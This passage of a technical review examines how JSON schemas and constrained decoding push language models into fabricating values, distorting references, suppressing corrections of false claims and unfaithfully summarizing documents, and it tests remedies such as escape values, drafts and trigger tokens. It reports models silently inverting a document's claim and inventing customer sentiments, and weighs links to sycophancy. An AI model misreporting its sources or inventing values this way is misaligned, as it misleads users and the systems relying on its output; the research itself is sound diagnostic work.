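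They found three differences or similarities between the isolated requests and the task prompts:

- Surprise: How improbable the model found the words of the false claim was almost perfectly correlated between the two versions (r = 0.96). The hidden states for those words were also nearly identical.
- Attention: In the early layers, the false claim received only about 0.6 times as much attention in the task version. In the late layers, it received more than twice as much.
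- Separation: The hidden state of the last token, which determines how the reply begins, was similar in the early layers but clearly different by the middle layers.

On this account, the task draws attention away from the claim just as the model is settling on a reply, and attention returns to the claim too late to change that reply.

The evidence on surprise is weaker than it looks. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, and in the printed examples the instructions about format and commentary come after the claim. They cannot affect how the model processes the claim, so the surprise was bound to be similar. Surprise also doesn't show that the model recognized an error, because an obscure true claim can be surprising too, and the analysis did not include true claims for comparison.

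The other two findings have a different weakness, because every corrected claim in this analysis came from an isolated request and every accepted claim came from a task prompt. The separation in the middle layers could therefore reflect the extra instructions rather than a decision to go along with the claim. Attention is also hard to interpret, because the claim makes up nearly all of an isolated request and there is little other text to attend to. Comparing corrected and accepted claims within task prompts would help separate these explanations.

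### Steering the model toward correction

Changing a model's hidden states gives better evidence than a correlation. Chen and colleagues took 30 other false claims, averaged the difference between the hidden states for the isolated and task versions, and added that average to layer 11 while the model wrote its reply.

This raised the correction rate on the 134 claims from 0% to 58.2%. The rate started at 0% because the researchers chose claims that the model had failed to correct in a task, so it could only rise. On a 20-claim sample, the model corrected 50% of claims with the calculated change and 10% with a random change of the same size, so the direction of the change matters. When told to check the facts, the model corrected 20.5% of the 134 claims. For Qwen3.5-9B, these rates include replies that only expressed doubt about the claim.

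Llama 3.1 8B improved much less, from 39.6% to 53.7%.

Steering also lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on a sample of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 77.6% to 61.0%. A second method, which strengthens the model's representation of the claim itself, corrected only 32.8% of the claims but did not lower the MMLU-Pro score.

The experiment shows that this part of the model's processing influences whether it corrects a claim, but not that the model had recognized the error and withheld the correction. The added difference points from task prompts toward isolated requests, so adding it may only weaken the effect of the extra instructions. Checking whether the steered replies still followed the requested format and length would help settle this, but the researchers did not report such a check.

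### Is distortion a kind of sycophancy?

Niimi suggests that attributing a real conference paper to a false journal "might be characterized as constraint-based sycophancy", but leaves open whether this error and sycophancy share a mechanism.

Distortion under formatting constraints resembles sycophancy and accepting a false premise in that the answer looks like what the user asked for at the expense of the truth. All three could also share an origin in training, if rewards favor apparent compliance over accuracy.

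But the user in Niimi's experiment expressed no belief about where Autoformer appeared. Someone who asks for journal articles presumably wants real ones, so naming a journal that didn't publish the paper defeats the purpose. A false reference pleases only a user who doesn't check it, while a sycophantic answer can please even someone who knows what the model is doing.

Niimi also offers a different explanation. Famous conference papers may be the easiest for a model to recall, and it may adapt those instead of retrieving less familiar journal articles. This shortcut in recall would have little to do with pleasing the user.

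The component test also gives some reason to treat the two as separate failures. Background about the user, including claims of expertise, added only 0.4 points to the rate of flat false statements, while the ban on commentary added 10.1. However, the background did not assert that the claim was true, so it put only mild social pressure on the model. Chen and colleagues also distinguish the pressure of a task from the pressure of a user's belief.

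The case for calling distortion a kind of sycophancy would be stronger if training a model to be less sycophantic also made it give fewer false journal details. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### When a model corrects what it should only report

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models often fail to summarize a false document accurately when asked. This suggests that training does not simply teach models to put instructions before truth. The failure is the opposite of correction suppression, because the model changes a claim it was asked to report.

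The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair are the same except for the main claim, which agrees with what models generally believe in one version and conflicts with it in the other. Models had to summarize each document in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure is the difference between the two versions:

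faithfulness gap = faithful summaries of agreeing documents (%) − faithful summaries of conflicting documents (%)

The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 points across 22 models and training checkpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and faithfully summarized only 66.7% of the conflicting documents. Models failed in different ways. On safety-related topics, Claude often refused, while one version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, reported the opposite of the document's claim in 46.9% of its summaries without indicating that it had.

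The problem is linked to how developers train models. Tulu 3 70B had a gap of 4.2 points after learning from example answers and 31.2 points after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated that stage with pairs rebuilt to prefer faithful summaries, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This shows that preference data can change how closely a model follows its source, but it does not show whether similar data would stop a model from filling in a missing sentiment.

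A restrictive format made little difference here. On safety-related topics, open-weight models had an average gap of 30.6 points when they answered a question in one sentence and 33.0 points when they had to choose one of three labels. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that removing the chance to hedge widens the gap, but the two tasks also require different things. The one-sentence limit on the summaries may itself have discouraged disclaimers, but the main experiment did not test this.

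The researchers told 15 models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own. This made most of them more faithful, but five became less so. Gemma 3 12B had often handled false claims about safety and social topics by restating them and adding a separate disclaimer. The instruction prohibited the disclaimer, and the model's share of faithful summaries on those topics fell by 26.3 percentage points.

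## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

As the loss of Gemma 3 12B's disclaimers shows, a remedy can do harm if it doesn't fit the failure. The four failures need different ones:

- Fabrication: add an escape value to every field that might have no true value.
- Distortion: relax the requirement that the real facts do not meet. A form for references could accept up to ten articles, allow null for the issue number, and include a field for the type of publication, so that Autoformer could appear as the conference paper it is.
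- Correction suppression: drop the ban on commentary, or add a notes field to the form. (Steering a model's hidden states also restored some corrections, but it requires access to the model's internals and lowered accuracy on other questions.)
- Lower accuracy on answerable questions: let the model reason before the format applies.

The looser reference form and the notes field are reasonable ideas, not experimental results.

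### Rewriting the support-ticket form

Suppose the original form has these three fields, all required:

```
"customer_sentiment": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["positive", "negative", "mixed", "frustrated"]
},
"complaints": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": {"type": "string"},
  "minItems": 1
},
"representative_quote": {"type": "string"}
```

When a ticket has no transcript, every valid output still contains a sentiment and at least one complaint. Five changes allow an honest answer.

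1. Add "insufficient_evidence" to the enum. This has the best evidence, because GPT-5.5 stopped inventing sentiments when Usman's form had escape values. Most of the open-weight models went on inventing reactions, so the change helps only if the model uses the value.
2. Allow null for the quote. GPT-5.5 already wrote "no quote available" in this field, so null mainly helps the software, which would otherwise have to recognize every such phrase.
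3. Remove the minimum number of complaints, and allow null there too. An empty list can then mean that the customer spoke but did not complain, and null that there is nothing to go on. Usman added escape values to several fields at once, so the results do not show how much each one contributed.
4. Add a status field that software can read. Sethi and colleagues tested something similar in prose, and their OK-or-FAILED line eliminated most dishonest answers.
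5. Add a field for the passage that supports the sentiment. This is reasonable but untested here. A separate quote field is not enough, since GPT-5.5 left the customer's quote blank on Usman's tickets and still invented the sentiment.

The new passage field should come first, because OpenAI's service writes fields in the order the schema lists them. The model then has to look for evidence before it chooses a sentiment.

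```
"sentiment_source": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "description": "The customer's exact words, or null if none"
},
"status": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["answered", "insufficient_evidence"]
},
"customer_sentiment": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["positive", "negative", "mixed", "frustrated",
           "insufficient_evidence"]
},
"complaints": {
  "type": ["array", "null"],
  "items": {"type": "string"}
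},
"representative_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
```

For the ticket without a transcript, an honest model can now write "insufficient_evidence" twice and null three times.

A model can also contradict itself by reporting insufficient evidence in the status field and "frustrated" in the sentiment field, much as some of Usman's models did. A program could discard the sentiment whenever the status is "insufficient_evidence".

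A reply in *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suggests a stricter design with two alternative objects. One holds the ordinary fields and the other only reports that information is missing, so the model cannot fill in the fields and also report missing information. OpenAI does not allow alternatives at the top level of a schema, so they have to go inside an outer object. The reply includes no test of the idea.

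### What the providers document

OpenAI has a separate channel for safety refusals, but a developer should not rely on it to report a missing transcript, which is not a safety matter. OpenAI's guide suggests prompting the model to return empty values or a specific sentence when the input does not suit the task. That works in a text field, but a required enum accepts an empty value or a sentence only if the developer has included it among the allowed values.

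Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes two features, one for JSON answers and one for tool calls. An older version of Anthropic's guide says that constrained decoding will prevent missing required fields. Constrained decoding would also block prose refusals like those Claude Haiku 4.5 gave in Usman's test, but the test cannot show what the model would have written instead.

Refusals on policy grounds work differently. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when the company's safety classifiers stop a response, it ends with the stop reason "refusal". In a batch of requests, Anthropic returns a refused request as a success with that stop reason, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it.

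Google's *Structured outputs* describes responses that follow a supplied schema and recommends them for extracting data and classifying text. A guide to Google's Python software on the documentation site Mintlify shows how to make a field nullable, using the example of an age that can be null or a whole number from 0 to 20. For a 35-year-old, this schema would allow only null or a false age, so adding null does not fix a range that is too narrow.

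### Reasoning before the format applies

The simplest way to let a model reason is to put a reason field before the answer field. This needs no second call, but the model has to reason inside the JSON.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues compared the reason field with two-pass generation on Last Letter, enforcing the format and the four-letter rule in both. The reason field did better for two of six Qwen models and worse for the other four. With Qwen3-1.7B, for example, accuracy was 45.4% with a reason field and 66.1% with two passes. Two passes had an advantage in this comparison, because a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, always did the second pass. But the reason field was also less consistent across prompt wordings. For two of the newer models, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 27 to 28 points, compared with less than 3 points for two passes.

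#### Switching the constraint on with a trigger

*Thinking Before Constraining* avoids the second call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token. The software then starts masking, and the model has to finish with valid JSON.

Nguyen and colleagues first switched on the JSON constraint when the model produced either an opening curly bracket or the token that marks the end of a reply. The bracket sometimes triggered the constraint before the model had finished reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K was more than 30% lower than with the end token alone. With only the end token as the trigger, the model finishes its reasoning, and the software then makes it add the JSON instead of stopping.

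The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B with the end token as the only trigger. The version with JSON enforced throughout had a reasoning field before the answer.

| Task | Free text | JSON enforced throughout | Two passes | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.2% | 48.9% | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| Last Letter | 41.9% | 28.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Shuffled objects | 1.0% | 15.7% | 27.0% | 39.2% |

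The trigger made the answers easier to score but did not improve the reasoning, which was identical to that in free text. In one puzzle about dancers who swap partners, the model correctly ended with the name Helga, but the scorer required the letter A. The trigger version then added a JSON answer containing the A. The prompts also asked for a plain-text answer, which probably disadvantaged the runs where JSON was enforced throughout.

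The JSON added only 5 to 20 tokens to each reply. In their later comparison, Nguyen and colleagues found that two passes nearly doubled the number of tokens.

#### Writing a draft first

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) also use two passes, but always enforce the format in the second. The model first writes a draft without format constraints, then produces the JSON under constrained decoding with the draft in its context.

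Their explanation for why this helps uses Z, the share of probability that the allowed tokens have before masking. They measure how far masking moves the model from its usual behavior by adding up a penalty for each token, averaged over possible outputs:

distortion = ln(1/Z₁) + ln(1/Z₂) + … + ln(1/Zₜ)

Suppose the JSON must begin with a curly bracket, but the model is more likely to begin with "The answer is" and gives the bracket a probability of only 0.05. Forcing the bracket adds ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, to the distortion. If the model writes a complete draft before the JSON, it might then give the bracket a probability of 0.9, so forcing it would add only about 0.1.

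Averaged over six models and four sets of problems, accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary constrained decoding to 43.5% with a draft. The team emphasizes this gain, but its results for free text show how much accuracy the method leaves unrecovered. These are the figures for MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Model | Free text | JSON enforced | Draft, then JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
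| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The draft recovered about three quarters of the loss for the two smallest models, but only a third for Qwen2.5 7B and about two fifths for the 14B model. Differences in scoring may explain some of the remaining gap.

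Writing a draft first may help more by giving the model space to work through the problem than by reducing distortion. In the paper's example, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and fill in a form with only an answer field. It wrote 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1, when it had no draft, and the correct answer, 14, when it wrote a draft first.

Writing a draft first requires a second call to format it, but a smaller model can make that call. On GSM8K, a 7B model that drafted and a 1.5B model that formatted together reached about 91% accuracy, compared with 86% for a 14B model under ordinary constrained decoding. Choosing among 13 drafts by majority vote raised average accuracy from 78% to 83%, but drafts after about the seventh added computation for little gain.

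#### Switching the constraint on and off

CRANE is for tasks in which a model mixes prose with formal expressions. The prompt teaches the model to put each expression between double angle brackets. The software applies the grammar only between those brackets, leaving the prose unconstrained.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical reason for letting a model write out its reasoning. If a form accepts only yes or no, the model has to answer in a single step. The paper proves that, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false, no model of the usual design can solve certain problems this way, such as determining whether a path connects two points in a network of any size. A model that can write out intermediate steps does not have this limit.

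CRANE was tested with nine models on word problems that had variables in place of numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 29% in free text with written reasoning, 29% under the grammar alone, and 38% with CRANE. Across the nine models, CRANE beat free reasoning by 2 to 10 points. Its answers were about as long as those from free reasoning, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B they were about six times as long as answers under the grammar alone (159 tokens versus 27).

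CRANE does not guarantee a valid answer, because the model might never write the opening brackets. Between 88% and 100% of its expressions were valid. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. Nguyen and colleagues report higher accuracy for their trigger on the same problems, but they judged answers by hand, while Banerjee and colleagues used an automatic solver.

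### When an honest draft has nowhere to go

The main tests of these methods used questions that have answers. For the ticket without a transcript, a good draft would read something like "Nobody transcribed the call, so the customer's mood is unknown." But if the form lists only four sentiments, the decoder still has to produce one of them, and the program will probably never read the draft.

Drafting could even favor a guess. Reddy and colleagues describe an optional version that writes several drafts, completes the form from each, and keeps the form with the least distortion. Suppose an honest draft gives the listed sentiments a total probability of 0.02, and a draft that guesses "frustrated" gives them 0.95. The sentiment then adds 3.9 to the distortion after the honest draft and 0.05 after the guess. If everything else is equal, the software keeps the form based on the guess. This follows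 from the selection rule, but the researchers did not observe it.

If the list included "insufficient_evidence", the honest draft would make an allowed value very likely, and distortion would also be low. Drafting therefore works well with an escape value but cannot replace one.

A very low Z could also serve as a warning. If a developer can see the token probabilities, the program could flag any field where the allowed values had only 2% of the probability before masking. Some flags would be false alarms, for instance when "annoyed" was the most probable word and the list contained only "frustrated".

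### Checking the finished form

The easiest check comes before the model runs. If the transcript is empty, an ordinary program can record "insufficient_evidence" without asking the model. This doesn't help when a transcript exists but contains no evidence of the customer's mood.

After generation, a program can search the ticket for the passage in the source field. If the passage isn't in the ticket, the model invented or altered it. The search doesn't show whether a real passage supports the sentiment, since "Great, thanks a lot" could come from a happy customer or a sarcastic one.

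A second model can check the meaning, but this requires another call and can produce many false alarms, as GPT-5 did when Liu and colleagues used it to check legal briefs. The second model may also make the same guess as the first, because both receive the high priority and the three earlier contacts as input. Asking it which of the customer's words support "frustrated" would probably work better than asking whether "frustrated" seems right.

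Self-reported confidence is a weak filter on its own, because models can report high confidence in wrong choices, as they did on the European court cases.

None of these checks measures how often the whole system fails. To estimate that, a developer can have people fill in a sample of tickets by hand and compare their answers with the system's. Ferguson and colleagues point out that inventing a value puts false information into a database, while omitting one loses true information. The developer should therefore calculate a separate rate for each error, because the two can do very different amounts of harm.

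### What a false value costs

Suppose a company processes 1,000 tickets a day, and 100 have no transcript. (All numbers here are invented.) With the strict form, the model guesses a sentiment for those 100 and gets 70 wrong. With escape values, it abstains on all 100, but also on 45 tickets whose transcripts did show the customer's mood. A person has to resolve the 145 blanks at $1 each, which costs $145 a day. The forms are otherwise equally accurate.

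| Use of the sentiment | Cost of a false value | Strict form, per day | Escape values, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which team calls back | $0.50 for a transfer | $35 | $145 |
| Sending an automatic credit | $20 | $1,400 | $145 |

The two forms cost the same when a false value costs about $2.07. If a false value costs less, the company saves money by letting the model guess, but it should then label the field as a guess.

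For a single ticket, filling in a value is cheaper than leaving it blank when:

chance that the value is right > 1 − (cost of a blank ÷ cost of a false value)

With the $20 credit, the model should answer only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. With the $0.50 transfer, the threshold is negative, so any guess costs less than a blank.

How much trouble a blank causes also depends on the software around the model. A refusal in prose causes about as much trouble as a null if the program catches it and sends that one ticket to a person. It causes far more if one unreadable reply stops the whole overnight batch. Needless blanks would cause almost no trouble if the company used the sentiment only in a monthly chart, because it could leave those tickets out.

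The company can choose separately for each field. It could require a best guess for the team that calls back and still allow "insufficient_evidence" in the field that triggers the credit.
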